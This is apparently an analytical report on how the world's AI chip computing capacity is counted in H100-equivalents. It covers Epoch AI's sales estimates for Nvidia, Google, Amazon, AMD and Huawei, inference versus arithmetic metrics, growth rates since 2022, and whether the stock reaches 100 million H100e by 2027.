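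However, the 10x figure is weak evidence of demand for large models. The token counts combine models of all sizes, and a token from the small model behind a search summary needs far less compute than one from Kimi K2.6. Providers also changed their prices over the period, which affects usage. Better methods let smaller models replace larger ones but also make large models useful for more tasks, so their net effect on demand is unclear. The estimate for engineers assumes that the whole profession will work like employees of two rich companies, and Apple's $300 is a spending limit, so actual spending may be lower. Emberson and Sevilla acknowledge most of these problems and still think demand is probably growing faster than supply.

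### The Inference Performance Index

These calculations assume that the chips read the whole prompt for every request. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference*, however, describes AI agents as working through a task over many requests, which often repeat much of the earlier conversation. A provider that has kept the KV cache can skip most of the reading, which removes arithmetic but leaves the memory traffic. Emberson and Sevilla describe long coding requests as especially limited by memory, which fits agents with a stored cache better than it fits the one-off requests in their model.

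Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index (IPI), published on November 9, 2026, rates chips on the work of AI agents. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) adds memory and communication between chips to the usual comparison of arithmetic speeds. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at the same time when each has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and involves about 1,000 new ones. The score therefore depends on arithmetic speed, memory size, bandwidth, links between chips and support for narrow number formats, each to the extent that it limits this workload.

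The gap between chip generations is wider on the index than in H100e. A GB300 scores eight times as high as an H200 on the index but counts for only 2.5 times as many H100e. It has only 1.7 times the bandwidth and twice the memory, so the 72-chip rack and 4-bit arithmetic probably explain much of the difference. Per H100e, a GB300 can serve about 3.2 times as many agents as an H200.

The effect on the world total is large. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the combined capacity of all chips sold to date rose 4.6x for agentic inference and 2.6x for 8-bit arithmetic between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. iXBT reports that by mid-2026 Blackwell chips supplied 73% of the inference capacity but only 50% of the arithmetic capacity. Google's TPUv7 supplied about 14% of the inference capacity.

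The 90% range for inference growth, 4.2x to 5.1x, covers uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies shipped, but not errors in the index itself, which could be larger. In a test with the model Kimi K3, GB300s reached about half of the predicted output, and the index doesn't account for how mature each chip's software is. If all chips fall short by half, the growth rate doesn't change. If only Blackwell chips fall short by half, growth drops to 2.9x or a little more, depending on how many were already in the 2025 total. That would remove most of the gap between growth in inference capacity and growth in arithmetic capacity.

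A single workload can't represent all inference either. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that the balance of arithmetic, bandwidth and memory size an agent needs varies substantially with its task and model architecture. Memory would carry less weight for a chatbot with short conversations than it does in the IPI.

Epoch AI expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier, and if new capacity kept growing at that rate, growth of the total would fall toward 3.3x a year. The next generation of chips also brings a smaller gain. Nvidia's Vera Rubin scores about 2.2 times as high as a GB300 on the index, while the ratio in H100e is 3.5. The H100e count understates what the switch from Hopper to Blackwell added for agents, but it would overstate what Rubin adds.

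Memory size may be one reason. In *More Performance From Every Byte*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Elmeleegy (2026) says memory per chip increased by only about 3% from Blackwell Ultra (the B300 generation) to Rubin. He also claims up to 30 times as much agentic output per dollar. This is the seller's best-case figure, and it covers software and price as well as the chip, so it doesn't directly contradict the 2.2x.

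### Where the H100e count works

H100e is a sound measure for questions about arithmetic, especially how much training a stock of chips could support. During training, chips process whole passages at once, much as they do when reading a prompt. Each parameter they fetch from memory is therefore used for many tokens, and arithmetic is usually the main limit. The count is still an upper limit on the work done. If utilization is 15% to 35%, as Denain and Wu assume, a million H100e would do the work of 150,000 to 350,000 H100s running at their peak. Comparing two fleets is safer than estimating absolute amounts, provided that the fleets have similar chips and utilization.

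A count of H100e can misstate inference capacity severalfold. If one company had a million H100e of H200s and another had a million H100e of GB300s, the second would have about three times the capacity to run agents, as measured by the IPI. Growth in H100e is therefore a poor guide to growth in the number of users or agents that the world's chips can serve, especially when buyers are switching chip generations.

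Companies that buy chips for inference can test them directly. Artificial Analysis counts how many coding agents a system can run per megawatt while meeting set speed targets. OpenAI judged its own inference chip, Jalapeño, on output per watt and response time. Mathur's *'We made a chip and it is fast'* reports the company's claim that, on Kimi K2.5, the chip had about 1.5 times the peak output per watt of the comparison system and 3.4 times lower latency. Such results apply to one model, one software version and one speed target, and obtaining them requires access to the hardware. Calculating H100e requires only a chip's specification and the number of chips, so analysts can apply it to fleets they cannot test.

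## How the world's AI chips are counted

To calculate the world's capacity in H100e, an analyst needs the speed of each chip type and the number sold. Chipmakers publish the speeds but rarely the numbers sold. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it orders, AMD rarely reports its AI chips separately from its other server processors, and Nvidia reports revenue instead of units. Epoch AI therefore infers the numbers from revenue, prices, occasional company statements and analysts' reports, using a different method for each chipmaker.

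### Nvidia: from revenue to chips

For each Nvidia chip type and quarter, the calculation is

chips sold = compute revenue × share from that chip type ÷ average price

Revenue is the most reliable of the three inputs. Nvidia reports its data-center division's revenue from "compute" (mostly GPUs and servers) separately from its revenue from networking equipment. Compute revenue was $38.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024, $102.3 billion in the next fiscal year, and $111.0 billion in the nine months to October 2025. Epoch AI assumes that hardware accounts for 95% to 99% of compute revenue and software and cloud services for the rest.

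The shares come mainly from what Nvidia's executives say when they present quarterly results. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia sold $11 billion of Blackwell chips. At an average price of $37,000, that is about 297,000 chips. The model spreads sales evenly across each fiscal quarter, and roughly two of this quarter's three months fell in 2024, so about 200,000 of the chips count toward the last calendar quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's January 2026 table lists 201,198.

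Prices are the least reliable input. Large buyers negotiate discounts, and Nvidia sells the same chip both alone and inside a server. In one breakdown, an eight-GPU H100 server cost 38% more than its GPUs alone. Dell, Supermicro and others assemble most of these servers, so Nvidia's average revenue per chip must be closer to the price of a bare GPU, but how close is unclear. Estimates for a GB200 rack, which holds 72 Blackwell GPUs, range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU, and Nvidia books part of that as networking revenue. Epoch AI uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU, which it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

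### Testing the Nvidia model

In late 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disclosed sales figures that outsiders could compare with their own. He said that through October 2025 the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion, which works out at $25,000 each. Epoch AI had estimated Hopper revenue at about $126 billion. How many chips that represents depends on the price:

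| Basis | Revenue | Average price | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's figures | $100 billion | $25,000 | 4.0 million |
| Estimated revenue, higher price | $126 billion | $30,000 | 4.2 million |
| Estimated revenue, Huang's average price | $126 billion | $25,000 | 5.0 million |

Huang probably would not have rounded 5 million down to 4 million, so a price near $30,000 fits the estimated revenue better. The full model, which uses different prices for each year, gives 4.3 million.

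That leaves $26 billion of revenue to explain. Huang's $100 billion may be heavily rounded. Some of the difference could also be revenue from server parts or software, or from A100s and Blackwells wrongly assigned to Hopper in the model. The model also does not include the L40, a lower-grade data-center GPU, so its sales are counted as Hopper sales. But one analyst forecast L40 sales of only $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023, far too little to explain the difference.

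The model's Blackwell count is too low. It gives 2.54 million chips through October 2025 (1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s). Huang's slide showed 6 million GPUs, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip as separate GPUs, so his figure comes to 3 million chips. Rounding can't explain the difference, because the model's count would be about 5 million by his method.

The model may assign too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, but that would explain less than half of the 460,000 shortfall in Blackwells. The 300,000 surplus Hoppers represent only about $8 billion, enough for some 200,000 Blackwells at around $40,000 each. The assumed Blackwell prices are therefore probably too high as well, or Nvidia sold more of the cheaper versions than the model allows for.

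The model's Hopper estimate closely matches Huang's number, but Epoch AI raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly to fit that number, so Blackwell is a better test of the method. If Huang's chip counts are right and the Blackwells missing from the model are as fast as the rest, the two generations total 11.6 million H100e, about 8% more than the model's 10.7 million.

### Google: from Broadcom's revenue to TPUs

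Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, which does the physical design and orders production from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion in AI semiconductor revenue for its 2024 fiscal year, and its executives have said that custom AI chips make up 65% to 70% of such revenue. That implies $8 billion to $8.5 billion in custom-chip revenue. The other main customer was Meta, which reported spending $987 million with Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates that Google accounted for $7 billion to $7.5 billion. For 2025, it estimates Google's spending at roughly $12 billion, about 90% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue.

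There is no public price for a TPU, because Google doesn't sell them on an open market. The model estimates what each version costs to make by adding up the processor die, the memory, the packaging that joins them, and parts such as the power supply. It then adds Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPUv7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500 at a gross margin of 60%. Margins of 50% and 65% are also plausible, and would give prices of $10,000 and about $14,300. The median estimate for the v7 is $12,000. The Information reported the same figure, but a semiconductor research firm put the price at only $8,000, even though its prices for three earlier TPUs agree with the model.

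The mix of versions affects the capacity estimate even more than the price does. At the model's prices, a billion dollars buys about 370,000 of the small v5e chips, or 74,000 H100e of capacity, but 244,000 of the newer v6e, or 226,000 H100e. Neither Google nor the press says much about the mix, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts. The experts say production switches quickly from one version to the next, which limits the number of quarters in which the mix is uncertain.

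It has since become harder to separate Google's purchases from those of other customers, because Broadcom is now also increasing shipments of TPUs to the AI developer Anthropic and of custom chips to OpenAI and Meta, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

### The smaller makers

Amazon is the clearest example of how wrong an estimate can be. In January 2026, You et al. estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. They had used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two data-center campuses built for Anthropic held 1.3 million, and they guessed that this was about half of the total. A month later, Amazon disclosed that 1.4 million had "landed", which was well below the range and made the estimate about 1.8 times too large.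 Epoch AI now uses Amazon's number, which lowers the total by about 740,000 H100e. It leaves out the newer Trainium3 for lack of evidence, so the corrected figure may be slightly low.

AMD reports sales of its Instinct AI chips and its ordinary server processors together as data-center revenue. AMD has said that Instinct sales exceeded $5 billion in 2024 and passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates the Instinct share, with ranges as wide as 25% to 40% of data-center revenue in a single quarter. It then divides the estimated Instinct revenue by reported chip prices to estimate how many chips were sold. Those prices range from about $10,000 for a discounted MI300X to $30,000 for an MI355X.

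For Huawei, it combines other analysts' counts to estimate 200,000 Ascend 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs in 2025, or 530,000 H100e. The 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 looks too narrow, because the analysts disagree by more than that. The brokerage Bernstein's estimate of 350,000 chips of each type would be about 390,000 H100e. The US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 Ascends in total would be less than 160,000 H100e, although it may cover only chips made entirely within China.

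Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, is the only maker that reports its unit sales in full. Its annual report lists 117,436 chips sold in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts an estimated 7,204 small chips for embedded devices, which leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s. At 0.26 H100e each, they total less than 30,000 H100e. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart based on H100e figures, puts Nvidia's new capacity in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100e, or about 32,000 a day, which is more than Cambricon's total for the year.

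### How far off the total could be

According to Epoch AI, most of the 90% intervals in the database span about a factor of two, or 1.5 in either direction from the median. The Nvidia intervals are narrower. For example, the January table gives an interval of 461,000 to 638,000 for the 541,000 B300s in the third quarter of 2025. Errors in different makers' figures partly cancel in the total if they are independent. An error in the Blackwell price doesn't cancel, because it affects every quarter in which Nvidia sold the chip.

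An outside market estimate gives a rough check. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) valued the market for AI processors and accelerator cards at $58 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The rows for that quarter in the January table add up to $51 billion. The table's total should be somewhat lower, because TechInsights appears to include AI CPUs and covers makers that the table leaves out. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes another check, which compares the memory, packaging and silicon wafers needed for the estimated chips with estimates of what suppliers produced.

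The total also depends on several choices about what to count. The most important is that chips are counted on delivery, although they may then wait months for a building, power and cooling. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts the company could ship "significantly more" but wondered whether customers would install the chips on time. About 22% of all the capacity delivered by the end of 2025 was delivered in the last quarter of that year. So if installation takes three months on average, the capacity running at the end of 2025 was about a fifth below the published total.

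The database also omits some makers. One is Meta, which has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, most of them probably old models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Others are Microsoft, which makes Maia chips, Intel, which makes the Gaudi line, and the startups Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova, which sell specialized processors. Epoch AI thinks these together are probably less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, partly since it thinks it would have heard more about any maker as large as AMD. At 10%, they would add about 2.3 million H100e to the total for the end of 2025. The database also excludes gaming GPUs, though some people run AI models on them.

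The choice of start dates has a smaller effect. The data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, around the start of 2023 for Google and in 2024 for the other companies. Even if those other companies had supplied 25% of all capacity in 2022 and 2023, the missing chips would add only about half a million H100e. That was roughly their share of new capacity in early 2024 according to Epoch AI's January table, although its Amazon figures were too high. Epoch AI also considers the gap negligible, but its reason is that these companies made under 10% of all AI chips in early 2024, which doesn't match its own table.

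The database never removes retired chips, but this matters even less. All the A100s and A800s (the version for China) sold since the start of 2022 amount to 320,000 H100e, so removing them all would reduce the total at the end of 2025 by less than 2%.

### The size of the stock

In January 2026, Epoch AI published a total of more than 15 million H100e and 10 gigawatts, which included Nvidia's and Google's sales only until about the end of October 2025. Epoch AI now puts the stock at about 20 million H100e with the rest of the year included, despite the cut to Amazon's figure. More than half of that stock was sold in 2025.

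The makers' shares in the next table combine the January data with Voronoi's figures for the last quarter of 2025, Cambricon's sales, and Amazon's own count of its Trainium2 chips.

| Maker | H100e sold through 2025 (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 13.6 | 66% |
| Google | 3.8 | 18% |
| AMD | 1.2 | 6% |
| Amazon | 1.1 | 6% |
| Huawei | 0.7 | 3% |
| Cambricon | 0.04 | 0.2% |
| Total | 20.5 | |

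Epoch AI also estimates that the first five makers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by then, so the average chip was about as fast as an H100. Nvidia made half of the chips but supplied two-thirds of the capacity, because its Blackwell chips are 2.5 times as fast as an H100, while many TPUs and Trainiums are slower.

Epoch AI, which updated the sales database on November 24, 2026, reports that capacity rose 2.6x in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The corrected data put the stock at about 12 million H100e in mid-2025, so it must have been near 32 million a year later. None of this growth came from Rubin, since Nvidia recorded no Rubin sales in the fiscal quarter that ended in July, according to Epoch AI.

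### Where the chips are

Sales figures show who made the chips but not where they went, so Epoch AI works that out from customs records and estimates of domestic production. It finds that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including the chips China makes itself), and about 18% in all other countries.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power after US controls on the H20 halted Nvidia's official exports. The comparison uses rated speeds, and Huawei's chips may perform less well in practice.

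Smuggling makes China's share of the world's AI chips uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's capacity, which implies a total of about 2 million. But the estimate of smuggled capacity ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, which would put China's share between about 8% and 14%. This uncertainty doesn't affect the world total, because chipmakers' sales already include the smuggled chips.

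Many large AI systems are available remotely through cloud services, as Pilz and colleagues point out, so a chip's location doesn't determine who uses it. US rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries, with some restrictions, and Epoch AI doesn't include that capacity in its smuggling estimates. Chinese developers may therefore have access to more computing power than the chips inside China provide.

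## How fast capacity has grown, and whether it rose a hundredfold

Published growth rates for AI computing capacity range from 2.3x to about 6x a year. They differ mainly because they measure different things over different periods. Some describe total capacity, some describe new capacity, and one covers only the largest machines.

| Growth per year | What grew | Period | Doubling time | Time for a hundredfold rise |
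|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3x | Installed Nvidia chips | 2019–2024 | 10 months | 5.5 years |
| 2.5x | The leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 9 months | 5.0 years |
| 3.3x | New capacity | 2022–2025 | 7 months | 3.9 years |
| about 6x | New capacity | 2023 | 5 months | 2.6 years |
| 2.5x | New capacity | since 2024 | 9 months | 5.0 years |
| 2.6x | Stock | year to mid-2026 | 9 months | 4.8 years |

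### Where the rates come from

The 2.3x figure dates from early 2025 and covers Nvidia alone. Epoch AI estimated the total cost of the GPUs in data centers whose GPU types and numbers were public, then compared it with Nvidia's data-center revenue. The known sites accounted for about a fifth of the spending, so Epoch AI scaled up each quarter's purchases to match the revenue, assuming that the unknown sites bought the same mix of chips. It then added up the chips' 16-bit speeds and removed chips as they failed, after five years on average. The total for the end of 2024 was 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 3.9 million H100s.

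That growth rate barely depends on the assumptions. Epoch AI tried average lifespans of three and nine years, delays of one and six months between sale and operation, and faster and slower price declines. Every variant gave 2.3x or 2.4x.

Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading individual AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5x a year. The number of chips per machine and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6x a year. This trend is weak evidence about the world total because it concerns only the largest systems and the data capture an estimated 10% to 20% of all AI supercomputer capacity. Its similarity to the 2.5x figure for new capacity since 2024 is probably a coincidence.

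The 3.3x figure is a growth rate for new capacity, because the trend was fitted to the H100e sold in each quarter. However, Epoch AI presented it in January 2026 as growth in the "total available computing capacity". The 90% interval was 2.7x to 4.1x.

Epoch AI's growth estimate may also be too low for the period it covers. Its table adds up to 71,000 H100e for the second quarter of 2022 and 3.9 million for the third quarter of 2025. A log-linear fit to the 14 complete quarters gives growth of 3.9x a year. Epoch AI probably also included the incomplete quarters at either end, which lower the result to 3.4x because the last one contains only about a month of Nvidia's and Google's sales.

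In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that new capacity grew roughly 6x in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived, and about 2.5x a year since 2024, so a single rate doesn't describe these years well. It also saw some evidence of a further slowdown, but this wasn't statistically significant and might only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

Comparing each fourth quarter with the one a year earlier shows a similar pattern. For Nvidia and Google, the two makers with data for the whole period, new capacity grew 5.9x in 2023, 2.9x in 2024 and 2.6x in 2025. Nearly all of the slowdown came between 2023 and 2024.

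### Why the stock tripled when new capacity grew 2.7x

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the stock tripled in 2025 while new capacity was 2.7 times that of 2024. Both figures can be checked against the January table, once Amazon's Trainium2 numbers are scaled down to the company's own count. (The table's last quarter is incomplete and has no rows for AMD, so the sums use Voronoi's figures for that quarter.)

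| Year | New capacity (million H100e) | Stock at year's end (million H100e) | Growth of new capacity | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | 0.28 | | |
| 2023 | 1.29 | 1.57 | 4.6x | 5.6x |
| 2024 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 4.0x | 4.3x |
| 2025 | 13.8 | 20.5 | 2.7x | 3.0x |

The stock grew faster than new capacity every year. The link between the two is

growth of the stock = 1 + growth of new capacity × share of the old stock that was delivered in its last year.

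At the end of 2024, 77% of the stock was less than a year old. Makers then delivered 2.67 times as much in 2025 as in 2024, so the stock grew by a factor of 1 + 2.67 × 0.77, or 3.05.

The 77% is unusually high. If new capacity had always grown 2.67x a year, the last year's deliveries would make up 63% of the stock (1 − 1/2.67), and the formula would give 1 + 2.67 × 0.63 = 2.67, so the stock would grow at the same rate as new capacity. The surge of 2023 and 2024 raised the share above 63%, which makes the stock grow faster because there is less old capacity relative to the new.

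This advantage fades slowly. By the end of 2025, the share of the stock added in the past year had fallen to 67%. If the capacity added each year grows 2.5x annually from then on, the stock grows 2.68x in 2026, 2.57x in 2027 and 2.53x in 2028. Even if makers delivered only as much in 2026 as in 2025, the stock would still grow by 67%.

Growth of the stock is therefore a lagging indicator, and new capacity is a better measure of whether the buildout is slowing. The formula can also be used to calculate growth in deliveries from growth in the stock. The stock rose 2.6x in the year to mid-2026, and about 71% of the mid-2025 stock was less than a year old, so deliveries in the year to mid-2026 must have been about 2.25 times those of the previous year.

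That is somewhat below the 2.5x trend and fits the slowdown that Epoch AI could not confirm. The figure is rough because rounding in the 2.6x alone could put it anywhere from about 2.2x to 2.3x, and the mid-2025 stock comes from the January table, which Epoch AI has since updated.

### A count that starts from nothing

Whether capacity rose a hundredfold depends heavily on the starting date, and the database records no chips sold before 2022. Epoch AI explains that sales since then should include the great majority of the Nvidia chips that still exist, since chips probably last three to six years and sales have grown so quickly. This justifies the cutoff for measuring today's stock, but not for measuring growth since 2022, because the count treats the stock at the start of that year as zero.

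Epoch AI's older series on installed Nvidia chips gives an idea of what is missing from the database. It puts their combined capacity at 3.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s at the end of 2021, equal to about 340,000 H100s at the H100's 16-bit rate. Those chips would add only 1% to the mid-2026 stock, but their capacity exceeded everything the database had recorded by the end of 2022.

The next table compares the stock at several earlier dates with the roughly 32 million H100e of mid-2026, first as the database counts it and then with the older Nvidia chips included in both totals.

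| Starting date | Counted since 2022 (million H100e) | Rise to mid-2026 | With older Nvidia chips (million H100e) | Rise to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 0 | undefined | 0.34 | 96x |
| End of March 2022 | 0.05 | 690x | 0.38 | 84x |
| End of June 2022 | 0.12 | 270x | 0.45 | 71x |
| End of 2022 | 0.28 | 113x | 0.62 | 52x |
| End of June 2023 | 0.64 | 50x | 0.98 | 33x |
| End of 2023 | 1.57 | 20x | 1.91 | 17x |
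| End of 2024 | 6.7 | 4.8x | 7.1 | 4.6x |

In the database's own count, moving the start from March to December 2022 reduces the rise from 690x to 113x. The early ratios are so large because the count had only just begun, not because the world's computing capacity grew sixfold in those nine months. With the older chips included, the same change reduces the rise from 84x to 52x.

A second flaw is that the count includes AMD, Huawei and Amazon only from the first quarter of 2024. Recorded new capacity rose by about two-thirds that quarter, but by only 30% counting only Nvidia and Google. Over the whole year, new capacity grew 4.0x with the three added companies and 3.1x without them. AMD and Amazon sold AI chips before 2024, so some of the recorded growth comes from better coverage.

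With both flaws corrected, the stock has grown about fiftyfold since the end of 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. The hundredfold rise in the uncorrected database is an artefact. Even fiftyfold may be too high, because Epoch AI's installed series puts Nvidia's chips alone at about 860,000 H100-equivalents at that date, well above the 620,000 in the table. From that base, the rise to mid-2026 is 38x.

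By mid-2026, capacity was 96 times the figure for the end of 2021, but that earlier figure counts only Nvidia chips. If other makers held a quarter of the world's capacity at the time, roughly their share of sales in early 2024 excluding Google, the stock was about 450,000 H100e and the rise was 72x. A hundredfold rise would bring the stock to 45 million H100e, which it would reach around the end of 2026 at recent growth rates, five years after the starting date. Steady growth of 2.5x a year would also take about five years to produce a hundredfold rise.

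As an independent check, the installed computing capacity of Nvidia chips from before the Blackwell generation grew a hundredfold in about five and a half years, from mid-2019 to the end of 2024. The starting level is again uncertain, because Epoch AI had tried to collect data on only the 20 largest clusters for the years before 2019.

Measuring the new capacity sold each quarter avoids the problem of the missing stock, because it doesn't depend on earlier sales. Quarterly sales grew 63-fold in three and a half years, from 71,000 H100e in the second quarter of 2022, the first complete quarter, to about 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025. They averaged about 5.7 million a quarter in the first half of 2026, 79 times the starting value. A hundredfold increase requires more than 7.1 million a quarter, which sales would have reached around the third quarter of 2026 if they were still doubling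 every year.

This ratio is also inflated because Nvidia is the only company that the database covers from the start. Nvidia's new capacity grew 41x over the same three and a half years, or 2.9x a year. A hundredfold rise in new capacity within about four and a half years is therefore roughly right for the database as it stands, but too high if the same companies are compared throughout.

### How much was money and how much was better chips

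Buyers get more computing power each year in two ways. They spend more, and each dollar buys more:

growth of new capacity = growth of spending × growth of price-performance

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, lists this rate alongside the 2.5x annual growth in new capacity. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 suggests that spending on chips grew about 1.7x a year.

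The result is plausible, but the two rates don't cover the same years. The 49% rate covers 2023 through 2025, while the 2.5x rate covers 2024 into 2026. They also use different units. Epoch AI calculates price-performance in TPP, the export-control measure, and a GB300 counts for a third less in H100e than in TPP.

Epoch AI's quarterly spending figures avoid both problems. In constant 2025 dollars, they add up to $38.9 billion in 2023, $120.3 billion in 2024 and $196.0 billion in 2025. The split for matching years follows.

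| | 2024 over 2023 | 2025 over 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 3.1x | 1.6x |
| Price-performance in TPP | 1.23x | 1.91x |
| Price-performance in 8-bit arithmetic | 1.23x | 1.68x |
| New capacity in H100e (spending × 8-bit price-performance) | 3.8x | 2.7x |

Using the 8-bit row lowers the GB300's score by a third and doesn't change the other chips' scores. For 2025 the product is 2.7x, the same as the growth in new capacity that Epoch AI reports. Using the TPP figure would have given 3.1x.

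Capacity grew for different reasons in 2024 and 2025. In 2024 almost all of the growth came from higher spending. Buyers were still purchasing the H100 and H200, whose price had hardly changed, and price-performance had risen only 6% a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024. In 2025 spending grew by just over 60%, and better chips contributed about as much as the extra spending because Nvidia had switched to Blackwell. A GB300 delivers 2.3 times as much TPP per dollar as an H100. The annual average of 49% therefore reflects a jump between chip generations rather than steady improvement.

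Some of the 3.1x growth in spending for 2024 again reflects coverage. AMD, Huawei and Amazon account for about $13 billion of that year's spending but none of 2023's. Without them, spending grew roughly 2.7x. The surge itself is real, since Nvidia's compute revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2023 to $38.9 billion the following year.

Price-performance also depends on who makes the chips. Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners' margins, which are typically lower than Nvidia's. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on a TPU v6e buys 2.5 times as much TPP as one spent on a GB300. When spending moves from Nvidia's chips to Google's, measured price-performance rises even if no chip has improved. An outside customer would pay more for a TPU than Google does, so its gain would be smaller.

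Over longer periods, the contribution of better chips looks more modest. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading supercomputers grew 2.5x a year, while their hardware cost grew 1.9x and their power needs 2.0x. Performance per dollar therefore grew about 1.3x a year. Epoch AI likewise puts the historical gain in cost-effectiveness at around 30% a year.

Capital expenditure at the largest cloud companies has grown by 70% a year. If spending keeps growing at that rate, new capacity would grow 2.2x a year with the long-run gain of 30% in capacity per dollar, or 2.5x with the recent gain of 49%. Which rate is more likely depends mostly on Rubin's price. A Rubin chip counts for 3.5 times as many H100e as a GB300, so unless its price rises by the same factor, it will boost the growth of new capacity as Blackwell did in 2025.

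### A hundred million H100s by 2027

The best-known projection in H100e comes from AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI development published in April 2025. Its *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock would grow 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100e to 100 million by the end of 2027. It attributed 1.35x a year to more efficient chips and 1.65x to making more of them, a different split from the one above.

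The figure has since appeared in Digital Today, a Korean news site, whose report on the views of Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, included a projection of 100 million H100s "by 2027". Suleyman (2026), in *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, instead predicts a 1,000-fold increase in "effective compute", not in the chip stock, by the end of 2028. At 2.5x a year, the stock would grow about twelvefold between April 2026, when he published the essay, and the end of 2028. Suleyman also cites research in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, which would contribute a factor of 17. Together these give a factor of about 200, so the remaining factor of five would have to come from elsewhere, for example from developers using a larger share of the world's chips for each training run.

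So far the stock has stayed close to AI 2027's forecast. Growing at 2.25x a year, 10 million H100e would reach 28 million by mid-2026 if the forecast started in April 2025, or 34 million if it started at the beginning of that year. The actual figure was about 32 million. AI 2027's starting figure was somewhat high, but the stock then grew faster than forecast. Epoch AI's data give 6.7 million for the end of 2024 and about 9.3 million for the end of March 2025.

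To reach 100 million H100e by the end of 2027, capacity has to grow another 3.1x in eighteen months, or 2.1x a year. Chipmakers delivered about 11 million H100e in the first half of 2026, and the table projects deliveries from there at several growth rates. The last column includes only chips delivered by the end of September 2027, because it assumes they take three months to install.

| Growth of new capacity per year | Delivered by the end of 2027 (million H100e) | Running at the end of 2027 (million H100e) |
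|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 60 |
| 1.5x | 83 | 72 |
| 2.0x | 102 | 85 |
| 2.5x | 123 | 98 |

New capacity has to grow by a little over 1.9x a year for deliveries to reach 100 million H100e in time. Growth since 2024 has been well above that rate, but it was closer to the required rate in the first half of 2026, when deliveries of 11 million H100e were only about twice those of the first half of 2025. Figures for Google's chips in the following quarter are more encouraging for the forecast. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 2.5 times what the January table lists for the third quarter of 2025.

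The projection will therefore likely come true for chips delivered by the end of 2027, provided that growth doesn't slow much further. Chips in operation would fall slightly short even with the full 2.5x. The projection fails if "by 2027" means the start of that year, when the stock will probably be around 50 million H100e.

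## How much of this capacity frontier developers use

No developer can train a model on the world's whole stock of chips. The chips have many owners, a developer spreads its capacity over several sites, and only part of that capacity goes into training the next model. The sizes at the end of 2025 were very different:

| Quantity | Size at the end of 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips running worldwide | about 16 million H100e | 3.0x in 2025 (chips delivered) |
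| Chips used by OpenAI | 1.7 million H100e | 4.5x in 2025 |
| The largest single site | 0.47 million H100e | 3.3x since August 2024 |
| One large training run (illustrative) | 0.1 million H100e for 90 days | 5x since 2020 |

If chips take three months to install, 16 million of the 20 million H100e delivered by then would be in place. The size of a training run is the total computation it uses, so it depends on how long the chips run as well as on their capacity. OpenAI's capacity and the largest training runs have been growing faster than the world's stock of AI chips, a trend that can't continue indefinitely.

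### Five developers

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the computing capacity used by five frontier developers. The estimates cover all the chips a company uses for research, training and inference, whether it owns or rents them. The table gives the medians in millions of H100e. The 2024 values come from the documentation.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
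|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 4.5x |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 3.8x |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 5.7x |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 4.0x |
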